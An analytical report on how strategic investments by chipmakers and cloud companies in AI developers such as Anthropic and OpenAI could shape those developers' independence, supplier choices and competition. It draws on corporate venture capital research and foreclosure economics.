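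Many of these terms have changed. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that it could offer its products on any cloud and that Microsoft's licence, which runs to 2032, was no longer exclusive. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, now up to a fixed total. Its products must still appear first on Microsoft's cloud, unless Microsoft cannot and chooses not to support them. Microsoft's exclusivity had begun to break down before it gave formal permission. *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (Foley, 2026) points out that OpenAI already had deals with Amazon's and Google's clouds by then.

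The minimum amounts Anthropic has promised to spend with Amazon and Google are now about 27 and 40 times their 2024 levels, respectively, and several times larger than the sums those companies have invested in Anthropic.

### Commitments, targets and scarce chips

A purchase commitment limits a developer because money promised to one supplier cannot go to another. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a reading of the revised prospectus, puts the total of Anthropic's commitments of every kind at about $895 billion. About $214 billion of that is conditional or can be cancelled, for example if a data-centre company fails to find financing, and nearly all of this part falls due after September 2027.

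Google's direct share of Anthropic's future spending is about 14%, Amazon's 12% and Broadcom's 14%, so no single supplier has most of it. But Google's position is stronger than its direct share alone would make it, because the chips Broadcom leases to Anthropic are Google's TPUs. Together, the two companies' contracts make up more than a quarter of the total.

A commitment to a single supplier is much more restrictive. The clearest case is OpenAI's planned Ohio campus, where Nvidia obtained exclusivity in return for its guarantee, without needing shares or votes.

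Some investors hand over part of their money only if the developer meets a target. In April 2026 Google promised Anthropic $10 billion immediately and up to $30 billion later. According to Rijo, Google's later payments depend on revenue targets, while Amazon's depend on computing capacity. Anthropic blacked out the targets in the published contracts, so outsiders can't tell how demanding they are. Capacity targets reward a developer for using more of the investor's computing, while revenue targets reward it for selling more and could discourage it from delaying a model.

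An investor doesn't have to object to safety testing if its contract already makes the delay expensive. Suppose an investor must pay a developer $5 billion once the developer's revenue reaches a certain level, and the managers want three more months to test a model for dangerous abilities. The delay postpones the $5 billion as well as the sales. A developer that can borrow at 9% could cover the gap for about $110 million in interest. One that can't borrow might not be able to pay for its computers.

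Anthropic is now well protected against investors withholding conditional money. About $10 billion of Google's conditional money remained after the November share sale, and Amazon had another $15 billion available in June, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). The total is less than a fifth of the $131 billion that, by Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had before it sold shares to the public.

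A chipmaker could exert stronger pressure through priority for scarce chips. Moving a developer down the queue could slow its work for months, and the developer might never learn why. If Nvidia broadly fills orders in sequence, as Huang says, it has little room to do this. Cloud companies, however, have treated their partners better than other customers. FTC staff found discounts much larger than some publicly advertised ones, and Microsoft built a supercomputer for OpenAI's exclusive use.

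Anthropic's accounts give an idea of what a shortage of computing costs a developer. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5.0 billion of computing under short-term contracts, at a much higher price than under its long-term ones. Its computing and infrastructure costs rose from 48 to 58 cents per dollar of revenue. A supplier that can spare a developer that expense has bargaining power, whether or not it owns shares.

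### Sales, information and the next round

Cloud companies also sell developers' models to their own business customers. In the first nine months of 2026, about 44% of Anthropic's revenue came through cloud marketplaces, where the cloud company bills the customer, takes a fee and passes on the rest. The share was 11% in 2023 and 47% in 2025. Anthropic told prospective shareholders that Amazon, Google and Microsoft "simultaneously serve as our investors, customers, distribution partners, and competitors".

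A marketplace owner can promote its own model or raise its fee, and customers who already buy everything else from that cloud may be reluctant to leave. Anthropic's dependence on the marketplaces seems to be falling. Their share was 48% in the first half of the year and, judging from the nine-month figure, about 40% in the third quarter. Selling through three competing clouds also gives Anthropic some protection, because a customer unhappy with one can often buy the same model from another. Nvidia and AMD don't have comparable leverage because they don't run the main marketplaces for Anthropic's models.

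The FTC's documents are most revealing about the information that investors get from developers. One cloud company received weekly revenue trends and customer updates from its developer partner. At least one had access to the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them. Companies also exchanged engineers, whom one company described as the main way of transferring technology. An investor that builds rival models can learn from a developer in these ways without trying to control it.

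This also strengthens the case that investment helps chipmakers learn what future models will need, at least for those that are also cloud companies. One of these companies wrote that its partnership provided a "multi-year crystal ball into the future needs of AI infrastructure". Anthropic has worked with Amazon on the design of future Trainium chips. The documents do not separate the effect of the shares from that of the cloud contract, which would have brought the two companies' engineers together even without the investment. The FTC did not study Nvidia's investments.

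A developer that expects to need more money also has reason to keep its current investors happy. If an investor that knows the company well declines to join the next round, others may take this as a sign of trouble. This is a small risk for Anthropic, which raised a record $81.3 billion in its public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Reflection AI, a much smaller developer, reportedly got 40% of a $2 billion round from Nvidia. If Nvidia stayed out of its next round, Reflection would have to replace a large part of its funding and explain why its biggest backer hadn't invested again.

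### What developers did after taking the money

Nvidia's investments have not stopped the large developers from buying from its competitors. Anthropic leased TPUs from Broadcom and made a supply deal with AMD after Nvidia first invested in it. OpenAI agreed to use Amazon's Trainium chips in the same funding round in which it took $30 billion from Nvidia.

The evidence is weaker for small developers. Nvidia and AMD both own shares in Thinking Machines, and the large order it announced in March 2026 was for Nvidia systems. It may simply have chosen them because they were the best product for its work.

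Anthropic has also continued to oppose Nvidia in public on export controls, the American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. Anthropic wants tight controls, while Nvidia wants to sell more chips to China. In spring 2025, after Anthropic described how smugglers moved chips into China, Nvidia accused it of telling "tall tales". Nvidia agreed to invest that November. Two months later, in an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, attacked the American decision to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. Nvidia still bought $10 billion of Anthropic's shares in November 2026.

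This is good evidence that Nvidia's investment did not stop Anthropic from speaking out on a question worth billions of dollars to Nvidia. But Anthropic can train on Google's and Amazon's chips, and Nvidia would lose a large customer by punishing it. A developer with no second supplier would take a bigger risk by speaking out.

In May 2026 Anthropic made a more surprising choice of supplier when it agreed to rent the Colossus data centres from SpaceX, the owner of its rival xAI. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX had run into connection delays and mismatched chips when it tried to link Colossus 1 to its other data centres. SpaceX therefore had spare computing power, and Anthropic was short of it.

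SpaceX first disclosed that Anthropic would pay it $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. Anthropic's own filing later put the maximum at $84.5 billion, according to IT之家's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Reuters report. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic and SpaceX* (2026) identifies two agreements in the filing, worth about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery. Either side can end them with 90 days' notice, but Cape Fear Advisors notes that Anthropic's prospectus allows no notice before January 2027, a restriction missing from SpaceX's earlier description of the deal.

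The contract shows that Amazon's and Google's stakes did not stop Anthropic from renting computing capacity elsewhere, even from SpaceX, which owns a competitor. It also gives SpaceX considerable power over Anthropic. At full delivery the rent would be about $9.3 billion a quarter, close to Anthropic's total spending on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. SpaceX could give notice on the first agreement in January 2027 and on the second in March, so Anthropic could lose part of the capacity by early April and the rest by the end of May.

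SpaceX would lose a great deal by doing so, because a single customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, provided 34.5% of its revenue in the third quarter. Anthropic also has a reason to leave. Cape Fear Advisors expects that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX contracts first, because it plans to replace expensive short-term computing as cheaper capacity becomes available.

### What would count as interference

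The most direct evidence of interference would be testimony or an internal message showing that a developer changed a supplier, withheld research or moved a release date because an investor wanted it to. Retaliation would also count, for instance if a chipmaker delivered late to a developer that had just criticised it but on time to similar customers. A clause requiring the investor's consent would count too, even if the investor never refused, because the developer could no longer decide alone.

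Documented restrictions on developers' suppliers and sales include Microsoft's former exclusivity, the rule that kept one developer from releasing models first on its own service, and Nvidia's exclusive position at the Ohio site. Developers accepted these terms in exchange for money, computing or credit, so "interference" may be too strong a word, but the terms did reduce their independence.

The public record is much less informative about research and safety decisions. The FTC staff did not try to establish whether anyone had broken the law, and an agreement that grants consultation rights doesn't show what was said in the meetings. Influence may also leave no documents, since managers who expect an investor to object may drop an idea before anyone outside the company hears of it.

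Comparing developers could reveal some of this influence. If developers that rely on Nvidia for both chips and funding were consistently quieter about export controls than those with other suppliers, that would suggest pressure, although companies that already agreed with Nvidia might also be more likely to accept its money. Stronger evidence would be a developer changing its public position soon after Nvidia invested, or speaking more freely once it found another supplier.

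## What happened to start-ups that took strategic money in other industries?

Large companies have bought minority stakes in start-ups since the mid-1960s, and economists have compared many of those start-ups with others that raised money only from independent venture funds. The samples cover thousands of companies, most of which have long since succeeded or failed, in drugs, computers, telecoms and other industries. Frontier AI has had only a handful of such deals, and nobody yet knows how they will turn out.

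### When should a founder accept?

Hellmann (2002), in *A theory of strategic venture investing*, modelled a founder's choice between an independent venture capitalist and a corporation with strategic aims. Both can supply money, but they differ in the help they give afterwards, because no contract can list every introduction, engineer or piece of advice that an investor might provide or withhold.

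Suppose an investor owns 10% of a start-up that will be worth $10 billion if it succeeds. Success is worth $1 billion to a venture fund. It is worth $1.5 billion to a corporation that would also earn an extra $500 million from its own products, so the corporation has more reason to help. But if the start-up would take $500 million of profit from the corporation, its success is worth only $500 million to the corporation. A corporation that would lose $2 billion of profit would do better if the start-up failed.

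In Hellmann's model, a founder's best choice of investor depends on how the start-up's product relates to the corporation's. If the products complement each other, the founder should take the corporation's money. If they compete mildly, the founder should go to an independent fund. If they compete strongly, the best arrangement is a syndicate in which an independent fund leads and the corporation invests passively.

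Nvidia's chips complement nearly every developer's models, so on this reasoning developers should welcome its money. Google and Amazon are harder to classify because they both supply developers and compete with them. They hold shares in Anthropic without ordinary votes, alongside many other investors. This arrangement resembles the syndicate that Hellmann recommended when the investor is a strong competitor of the start-up.

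*On the Strategic Use of Corporate Venture Financing for Securing Demand* (2002), a theory paper from the University of Namur, examines a motive closer to the one behind the AI deals. In its model, a company finances a venture to influence what it invents, so that the new product works well with the company's own. The company gains a customer and faces less competition from substitutes. Its alternative is to undercut its rivals on price later. For a chipmaker, the equivalent would be funding a developer that is still deciding which chips to design its models for. The developer would then buy the chipmaker's chips because its models were designed for them, even if the deal did not require it to.

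### Were start-ups with corporate investors more successful?

*The Determinants of Corporate Venture Capital Success* (Gompers and Lerner, 2000) followed 32,364 investments that venture funds, corporations and others made in private companies between 1983 and 1994. By spring 1998, 35.1% of the corporate investments were in companies that had gone public, compared with 30.6% for independent venture funds. A smaller share of the corporate investments were in companies that had gone into liquidation (14.6% against 18.7%).

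They then read the corporations' annual reports to see whether each start-up's business matched one of its investor's businesses. Of the investments where it did, 39.3% were in companies that went public. After they controlled for age, stage, location and industry, only these matched corporate investments did better than average. The result also held when they counted as matches start-ups that might become the corporation's customers or suppliers, and AI developers are customers of chipmakers.

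Corporations also paid more than independent funds. The start-ups they invested in had an average valuation of $28.5 million before the new money, against $18.1 million for those backed by independent funds, and the premium was 18% to 30% after similar adjustments. Corporations may have overpaid through inexperience, or they may have passed on to founders some of what they expected to gain in their main business.

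A higher success rate among start-ups with corporate investors could mean that the investors improved the start-ups (a treatment effect) or that they picked better ones (a selection effect). Only a treatment effect would mean that a chipmaker's money changes what happens to a developer. The ideal test would assign investors to start-ups at random, which researchers cannot do.

Chemmanur, Loutskina and Tian (2014), in *Corporate Venture Capital, Value Creation, and Innovation*, used patents to try to separate the two causes. They began with 2,129 venture-backed companies that went public between 1980 and 2004, 462 of which had a corporate investor. Those 462 produced 26.9% more patents than the others in the three years before going public and 44.9% more in the four years from then on. Later inventors also cited their patents more often.

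To deal with selection, they first matched each corporate-backed company with three independently backed ones that went public in the same industry and year and were similar in size, research spending, profitability and other respects. The corporate-backed companies still had about 25% more patents before going public and 45% more afterwards, although their lead in citations after going public mostly disappeared. Private companies publish no accounts, so the matching had to use figures from the year each company went public. This is a weakness, because by then the investor had often had years to change the company.

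Their other test covered 24,549 venture-backed start-ups, including those that never went public. It examined whether patenting rose more after the first funding round at start-ups with corporate money than at the others. The two groups had followed similar paths before that round. Read the same way as the earlier percentages, the gap was close to zero after one year, about 2% after two and 7.5% after five. This is much smaller than the gap among companies that went public, partly because most start-ups in the wider group filed few patents or none.

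This design removes any fixed difference between the companies, but corporations may still have been good at spotting start-ups that were about to take off. Chemmanur and colleagues thought a treatment effect more likely but could not rule out this kind of selection.

They offered two explanations for the effect. Start-ups patented more when their technology was close to the corporation's own industry, and corporations waited longer before giving up on a struggling company. A venture fund usually has to return its investors' money within about ten years, while a corporation has no such deadline. The effect was concentrated in drugs, chemicals, computers and electrical equipment, and they found none in software and internet companies. AI developers don't fit clearly into either group, because they sell software but, like drug companies, spend heavily on research before they have a product.

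*Dancing with the Giants* (Wang, 2024) handled the selection problem better, using data on 62,065 start-ups and 1,941 corporate funds between 1982 and 2023. Corporate funds invest their parent company's cash. If a conglomerate's medical division has a good year, its venture arm has more to invest in software start-ups, for reasons unrelated to how promising those start-ups are. Wang used such swings to isolate the effect of the money. The method assumes that the parent's good year affects the start-ups only through investment, which would be wrong if a parent with spare cash also bought more of their products or bought rival companies.

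On average, corporate money made start-ups less likely to fail and more likely to go public. But start-ups that took it before their first large venture round, known as Series A, became more likely to fail and less likely to go public. The benefit also faded when the corporate investor was one of the most active in the industry, and start-ups with such an investor more often sold themselves to another company. Wang notes that earlier researchers had disagreed about whether corporate money makes start-ups more or less likely to go public.

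Wang's patent results are the closest this literature comes to a measure of technical diversity. She separated disruptive patents, which replace existing technologies, from complementary ones, which add to them. After a corporation invested in an early-stage start-up, the start-up filed fewer disruptive patents, but only in fields related to the corporation's own market. Late-stage start-ups filed more patents in unrelated fields and slightly more complementary ones in the corporation's field.

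### The fear of being copied

A founder who wants corporate money has to show the invention to a company that may be able to copy it. In *Limitations to interorganizational knowledge acquisition*, Dushnitsky and Shaver (2009) studied 1,646 start-ups that raised money in the 1990s. Where legal protection for inventions was weak, a start-up was less likely to have a corporate investor that sold products in the same industry. They described a paradox in which the corporation will not invest before it has seen the invention, and the founder will not reveal it without protection.

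This complicates the comparisons of success. If the founders with the most to lose avoid corporate investors, the start-ups that accept corporate money are the ones for which it was relatively safe, and the average effect looks better than it would have been for the start-ups that stayed away.

*Swimming with Sharks*, by Katila, Rosenberger and Eisenhardt, examines when founders accept money from corporations that could take their technology. It covers 4,077 funding rounds at 701 ventures in five technology industries between 1979 and 2003. About one round in five included a corporate investor. Of the resource needs studied, the need for money had the largest effect. When a venture's need for money was one standard deviation above average, the probability of a corporate investor rose by 10%, compared with 4% for an equivalent increase in its need for manufacturing. Strong patent protection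 made no detectable difference. Founders relied more on secrecy and on waiting until a later round, when their technology was already part of a product and harder to take.

By these measures, frontier developers were likely to take strategic money, because they need more capital than any start-ups before them. The FTC's findings about access to models' outputs suggest that developers have difficulty keeping secrets from an investor that also runs their computers.

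Corporate investors also told Katila and colleagues that they often preferred not to have a board seat. A director must act in the start-up's interest, which may conflict with the corporation's, so a corporation with no director is freer to pursue its own aims. A former head of Sun Microsystems' venture arm said that "the interests of a corporation and a venture are seldom, if ever, aligned". Chipmakers have no votes or board seats at the leading AI developers, which limits what they can block but also frees them from a director's duties.

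Park and Steensma (2012), in *When does corporate venture capital add value for new ventures?*, studied computer, semiconductor and wireless ventures. They found that corporate money helped most when a venture needed specialised equipment or services that the corporation could provide, or faced an uncertain market. But close ties with one corporation could make it harder to get such equipment and services from other suppliers.

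Taking money from several competing corporations is one protection against this. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done so, but it used to be uncommon. In Katila and colleagues' sample, only a quarter of rounds with a corporate investor included more than one such investor.

### What investors learned, and when they left

Chemmanur and colleagues cite a 2005 finding by Gary Dushnitsky and Michael Lenox that corporations with programmes for investing in start-ups became significantly more productive inventors. According to Katila and colleagues, Dushnitsky and Lenox also found that corporations were more likely to invest, and to benefit, where patents gave the start-up weak protection. Dushnitsky and Shaver found that founders were most wary under those same conditions.

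Corporations can also learn from a start-up that fails. Zhang (2025), in *From Failure to Innovation*, found that corporate investors were more likely to cite a failed start-up's patents when the technology was new to the investors, and that they then explored neighbouring fields themselves. A chipmaker that backs an unusual AI lab could therefore benefit even if the lab closes, by carrying on some of its ideas.

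Ma, in *The Life Cycle of Corporate Venture Capital*, found that companies tended to start venture capital programmes after their own innovation had declined. They chose start-ups working on similar technology but with different knowledge, absorbed what they learned, and closed the programme when their own innovation recovered.

Nvidia doesn't fit this pattern, since it has invested most heavily while its products have sold better than ever. Its chip sales fund these investments, so it is more likely to stop because those sales fall than because its research recovers. Corporate venture programmes have shrunk in past market downturns. According to Gompers and Lerner, more than a quarter of the 500 largest American companies tried such programmes in the late 1960s and early 1970s, and the typical one closed after four years, once the market for new share issues had collapsed. Programmes revived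 in the 1980s, but their number fell by a third after the 1987 stock market crash.

Corporate programmes also ended much sooner than venture funds. In the 1983 to 1994 data, the average corporate investor made 4.4 investments over 2.5 years, while the average independent fund made 43.5 over 7.1 years. Corporate investors that invested mainly in businesses related to their own lasted considerably longer.

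Good returns did not guarantee that a corporate venture fund would survive. Xerox set up a $30 million fund in 1988 to turn its unused inventions into companies, and Gompers and Lerner estimate that the fund gained $219 million by 1996. Xerox closed it that year, before its planned ten years were up, and replaced it with a unit under tighter corporate control. *Resolving Muddled Objectives in Corporate Venture Capital*, published by MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, compares 59 of the most active programmes from 2017 to 2024 and warns that a mismatch between what the parent company wants and how the programme works is likely to be fatal.

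Some corporations went on to buy the start-ups they had funded. *Corporate Venture Capital and the Returns to Acquiring Portfolio Companies* examines 61 leading corporate investors between 1987 and 2003. They had already invested in one in five of the start-ups they bought. Those purchases destroyed value for the buyers' shareholders, although the same buyers did well from acquiring other start-ups. Anthropic was worth about $1.1 trillion at its offering price, so being bought by an investor is realistic only for much smaller developers.

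### Intel and the companies that made its chips useful

Intel is the closest precedent for a chipmaker that funds companies whose products need its chips. In the 1990s it supplied most of the processors in personal computers, but people had a reason to buy faster ones only if new software, graphics and accessories used the extra speed. Intel therefore invested in hundreds of outside companies through the venture arm it later named Intel Capital. It also promoted shared standards for connecting devices, such as PCI and USB, that other companies could use freely.

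Annabelle Gawer and Rebecca Henderson studied this strategy in a 2007 article. Intel believed that it lacked the skills to enter every market for complementary products, so it needed outsiders to enter them. Outsiders had good reason to hesitate, because if one succeeded, Intel could launch a competing product and squeeze the outsider's profits. A founder who foresaw this might never start. Intel had to make outsiders believe its promise to hold back, even though it would later be tempted to break it.

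Gawer and Henderson found that Intel made the promise believable partly by separating the staff whose job was to enlarge the market for processors from those who had to make a profit on complementary products. The first group could share technology with outsiders and support them even when another part of Intel wanted to compete with them. The promise had limits, since Intel did enter some complementary markets, including motherboards and the chipsets that connect a processor to the rest of a computer.

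Nvidia faces a similar temptation but has less reason to give in. It releases its own AI models, though none are among the leading ones, and a serious attempt to overtake its largest customers would push them towards other chips. Google, Amazon and Microsoft can't make Intel's promise, because they already sell competing models.

Intel's money couldn't create demand for a chip that customers didn't want. In 1999 Intel and several partners set up a $250 million fund for companies developing products for its new Itanium server processors, but Itanium sold poorly. Customers largely stayed with chips that ran their existing software. AI developers have kept buying TPUs and Trainium after taking Nvidia's money, which is consistent with this.

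Gawer and Henderson's study of Intel helps explain a chipmaker's motives, but it can't show how many companies would have made complementary products without Intel's investment. It covers one company's strategy and has no comparison group of start-ups that Intel did not fund.

### Drug start-ups that shared an investor

Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft own shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic, and the best evidence on how a shared investor affects competing start-ups comes from the drug industry. *Common Ownership and Innovation Efficiency* (Li, Liu and Taylor, 2019) studied drug start-ups and their venture capital investors. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the Wharton business school's publication, the paper's sample had 1,045 projects in Phase I, the first stage of human trials, from 481 American start-ups with 764 venture investors. About 39% of the start-ups shared an investor with a close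 competitor.

The researchers found that after a competitor made progress on a closely related drug, a start-up that shared an investor with that competitor was less likely to advance its own project or raise more venture money. Other funds often did not step in when the shared investor withdrew. The lagging start-up also tended to move its research to a field where the two would no longer compete.

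In 2012, two Boston companies, Intarcia and Rhythm, were testing obesity drugs with money from the same fund, NEA. By December, Rhythm had reached Phase II trials but Intarcia had not. NEA stopped funding Intarcia, which dropped its obesity drug and turned to diabetes.

A simplified calculation shows why a shared investor would do this. Suppose two start-ups each have a 30% chance of producing a drug worth $1 billion, and if both succeed they split the market and earn $500 million each. An investor that owns only the lagging start-up can expect $255 million from continuing its project. An investor that owns both can expect only $210 million more from continuing that project, because if both drugs succeed, the second just takes sales from the first. If the remaining trials cost $230 million, the first investor would continue and the second would stop.

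Stopping one of the two projects saves $230 million, but it also cuts the chance that patients get any drug from 51% to 30% and rules out price competition between two drugs. Li and colleagues found that shared investors held projects back more where research was expensive, which suggests that they wanted to avoid paying twice. They also did so more where the two technologies were similar and there were few other competitors, which suggests that they wanted market power for the surviving drug.

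The benefit is harder to demonstrate than the effect on lagging projects. Drug categories with more shared ownership produced more approved drugs per dollar of venture funding, but the researchers did not claim that shared ownership caused this. Selection could also affect their main result, since investors who deliberately back two similar start-ups may choose pairs in which the loser would have given up anyway. But the effect was stronger where the shared investor had a larger stake and therefore more control, as one would expect if ownership was the cause. In an earlier version of the paper, Li and colleagues described the harm to competition as limited to certain conditions, including markets with few competitors, and frontier AI has few competitors.

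The share of start-ups with an investor that also backs others in the same industry rose from under 10% in 1995 to over 50% in 2018, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Common Venture Capital Investors Are Reshaping the Startup Landscape* (2024). The effects depend on which start-up the investor funded first. Leccese found that a start-up whose investor had already funded a competitor raised more money than one without such an investor. The competitor funded first did worse, unless both investments came in the same year. Amazon invested in Anthropic more than two years before it invested in OpenAI, but Anthropic shows no sign of this disadvantage, since Amazon was still offering it additional money months after the OpenAI deal.

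Shared ownership can also encourage research. Anton, Ederer and colleagues (2024) showed in a theoretical model that companies invest too little in inventions that also benefit other companies, and that an owner with shares in all of them can correct this because it gains when any of them benefits. The argument applies in principle to AI developers, which gain a great deal from one another's published methods and former employees, but it requires an owner with enough influence to change what a developer spends on research.

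### What changes at the scale of AI

In 2021 Google's venture arm made 120 minority investments of about $15 million each, by Wang's estimate. Nvidia's $30 billion investment in OpenAI was 2,000 times as large. The difference in size matters mainly because it leaves researchers without a comparison group. They could compare a corporate-backed start-up with a similar one that had raised a similar amount from venture funds, but in 2023 no AI developer had raised billions of dollars a year from venture funds alone. The patent studies therefore can't show how Anthropic would have fared without Google and Amazon. Anthropic's record public offering shows that the largest developers now have an alternative to strategic money, but newer labs may not.

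The link between investment and purchases is also new, or at least nobody measured it before. Gompers and Lerner could see that a start-up was a possible customer of its investor, but not whether it had promised to buy anything. An AI developer that accepts a high valuation with a purchase commitment gets less than the valuation suggests. If it pays 10% more for computing that another supplier would sell for $30 billion, the commitment costs it $3 billion. The premiums that corporations paid in the 1980s and 1990s are therefore a poor guide to how much AI developers gain from strategic money.

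Wang's results on early investment probably carry over best to AI, where they apply to the smaller labs. She found that corporate money did harm under two conditions, a large stake in a young company and a dominant position among investors. Nvidia is Reflection AI's biggest backer and one of the most active investors in AI start-ups. Her findings make it plausible that labs with early money from Nvidia would do less work on the technologies most disruptive to it, such as rival chips or ways of training models with far fewer chips. However, she studied patents, and AI labs may patent little of their research. OpenAI and Anthropic were much more mature when Nvidia invested, and late-stage start-ups in her data generally benefited from corporate money.

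The drug findings apply less well to Nvidia, because Nvidia sells the equipment for duplicated research that a venture investor would have to pay for. If a lagging developer spends $10 billion on Nvidia's chips, Nvidia makes about $7.5 billion before operating costs at its latest margin, and it would lose that by persuading the developer to stop. The loss would be small while chips are scarce, but Nvidia would still have no reason to want fewer customers. Google is more like the drug investors, since it owns part of Anthropic and pays for the competing Gemini models itself, but it lacks the kind of control over Anthropic that made the effect stronger in the drug data.

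A small lab could still end up like Intarcia even if no one planned to reduce competition. If Nvidia declined to join its next funding round because the lab had fallen behind, other investors might stay away too, as they often did in the drug industry. The lab might then give up general-purpose models and specialise in robotics or medicine. There would be one fewer frontier developer, but AI companies as a whole would be working on a wider range of problems.

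## Can a supplier's stakes shut out rival developers or rival chips?

A lab that keeps all its investors can still fall behind if it can't get enough chips. A chipmaker that owns part of one developer profits a little when that developer's rivals do badly, so it has some reason to refuse their orders, deliver late or charge them more. Economists call such treatment input foreclosure. In customer foreclosure, a buyer stops purchasing from other suppliers, which may then sell too little to survive. Chipmakers' stakes could therefore leave fewer developers, or fewer kinds of chip for developers to use.

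*Partial Vertical Integration, Ownership Structure, and Foreclosure* (Levy, Spiegel and Gilo, 2018) cites some evidence from other industries. In several studies of American cable television, operators that owned networks tended to favour those networks and exclude others. Another study found that an oil refiner with its own filling stations charged higher wholesale prices in cities where it competed more with independent stations. But the railroad Union Pacific seems to be a counterexample. As it moved towards control of another railroad through a partial stake, the target's share price rose. Investors should have sold if they expected Union Pacific to make the target turn away competing railroads.

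### Financial interest and control

A share usually gives an investor a financial interest, meaning a claim on profits, and some control over the company's decisions. Salop and O'Brien (2000), in *Competitive Effects of Partial Ownership*, treated the two separately. A financial interest changes the investor's incentives, so it can affect how the investor runs its own business. Control lets the investor change what the company it invested in does.

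Google, Nvidia and the other holders of Anthropic's non-voting shares have a financial interest in the company but no control over it. A chipmaker in that position can still shut out rival developers (input foreclosure), because it decides whom to supply, but it can't shut out rival chips (customer foreclosure), because the developer decides what to buy.

Levy and colleagues worked out how large a stake must be before refusing a rival pays. Call the partly owned developer A and its rival B. Let L be the profit that the chipmaker loses by refusing B, after counting any extra chips it sells to A. Let G be the extra profit that A makes because B is weaker, and let s be the chipmaker's share of A. The chipmaker bears all of L but receives only s × G, so refusal pays only if

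s ≥ L / G.

The rest of G goes to A's other shareholders, who lose nothing on the chips.

### When the chipmaker has chips to spare

In a hypothetical case, B wants to order $10 billion of chips. The chipmaker's margin is 75%, about the same as Nvidia's, so it would give up $7.5 billion of profit by refusing the order. If it refuses, some of B's customers move to A. To serve them, A buys another $6 billion of chips, 60% of what B would have bought, and the chipmaker recovers $4.5 billion of profit. Its net loss, L, is therefore $3 billion. If A earns an extra $2 billion after paying for the chips (G), the chipmaker's stake, s, must be at least 1.5, or 150% of A, for it to break even. Even a chipmaker that owned all of A would lose $1 billion by refusing B.

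The result is not sensitive to small changes in these numbers. With a 15% stake, roughly what Amazon and Google each own of Anthropic, refusal would be profitable only if A bought at least 96% of the chips that B had wanted, or if A's extra profit reached $20 billion, twice the value of B's whole order. The margin matters more, since at a 20% margin L would be only $0.8 billion and a 40% stake would be enough to make refusal profitable. Nvidia's high margin, which critics often cite as a sign of its market power, also makes turning a customer away expensive.

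A chipmaker might collect more than its share of A's gain by overcharging A for chips, which economists call tunnelling. According to *Foreclosure and Tunneling with Partial Vertical Ownership*, partial owners can have more, equal or less reason to shut out rivals than a fully merged company, depending on how much profit the law lets them extract this way. Tunnelling wouldn't make the refusal profitable in this illustration, because the chipmaker would still lose $1 billion if it collected all of A's gain.

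Levy and colleagues found a further obstacle for a supplier that buys its stake from many small shareholders. These shareholders expect A to be worth more once B is cut off, and they won't sell for less. The supplier therefore pays for the gain when it buys the shares, and it still bears the loss on chip sales. This applies less directly to AI, where chipmakers have mostly bought new shares from the developers.

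### When chips are sold out

If the chipmaker can sell everything it makes, it can refuse B and sell the chips to another buyer at the same margin, so L falls to zero. Any stake in A, however small, then gives the chipmaker a reason to send the chips to A.

A small stake may give a supplier only a weak reason to favour a developer. Nvidia paid $10 billion in November 2026 for slightly less than 1% of Anthropic. If a favourable allocation earned Anthropic an extra $2 billion, Nvidia's share would be about $20 million, which it earns in gross profit about every half hour. If refusing chips to another developer created a 1% chance of losing a later $10 billion order from it, Nvidia's expected loss would be $75 million in gross profit. Small stakes could therefore decide who gets scarce chips mainly when the refused developer has no other supplier or would never find out about the favouritism.

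A shortage can also hurt independent developers even when the supplier refuses no one. Levy and colleagues describe a 1993 model by Patrick Bolton and Michael Whinston in which a buyer that merges with its supplier invests more and an independent buyer invests less. When the input runs short, the independent buyer is less likely to get it. In the same way, a developer with guaranteed chips can sign up large customers and hire staff well before a launch, while one that is unsure of its supply may hold back and have less use for the chips when they arrive.

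Huang's account of a GPU shortage and Anthropic's costly short-term contracts suggest that supply was tight in 2026. Part of the problem lies with Nvidia's own suppliers. Akimitsu compared the stages of AI production using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which sums the squares of companies' percentage market shares and reaches 10,000 for a monopoly. Advanced packaging scored 8,100 and the fast memory used in accelerators scored 4,174, equivalent to markets with 1.2 and 2.4 equally sized suppliers.

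Akimitsu argues that the danger at such points is losing the input, because a higher price for it barely changes the cost of the final product. This describes gallium well, but not accelerators. By Huang's figures, Nvidia's products make up well over half the cost of a data centre, so a chipmaker could seriously harm a developer just by raising prices.

In many cases, though, the chipmaker doesn't decide which developer gets its chips, because cloud companies buy most of them and choose who rents them. Google and Amazon also make this choice for their own chips. When Google's Gemini models use a scarce TPU, Google keeps all the profit. When Anthropic uses it, Google gets the rent and, through its shares, 13.4% of Anthropic's profit. When a developer in which Google has no shares uses it, Google gets only the rent. Google's stake therefore gives it a reason to put Anthropic ahead of other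 outside developers, but still behind Gemini. The larger bias comes from Google's ownership of Gemini and would exist even if Google had never invested in another developer.

### How a stake could shut out rival chips

Levy and colleagues also modelled customer foreclosure in a market with two suppliers and two buyers. Each supplier's first unit costs more to make than the next, so it needs enough sales to stay in business. If one buyer stops buying from the second supplier, sales to the other buyer no longer cover that supplier's costs, and it leaves the market. The remaining supplier can then charge both buyers more.

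The large upfront cost of a chip is its design. If a new accelerator costs $2 billion to design and each chip sells for $10,000 more than it costs to make, its designer must sell 200,000 chips to break even. If only two developers are large enough to be major customers and each would buy 150,000, losing either of them makes the design unprofitable.

A developer that drops the rival chip also loses, because it has fewer products to choose from and pays more afterwards. It would agree only if the chipmaker controlled it or paid it enough. If the chipmaker has control, a small stake is more dangerous than a large one, because the chipmaker bears less of the developer's loss. Suppose the chipmaker would gain $1 billion from its rival's exit and the developer would lose $4 billion. A chipmaker that owned the whole developer would not make it drop the rival chip, but one that controlled it with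 a 20% stake would bear only $0.8 billion of the loss and would go ahead.

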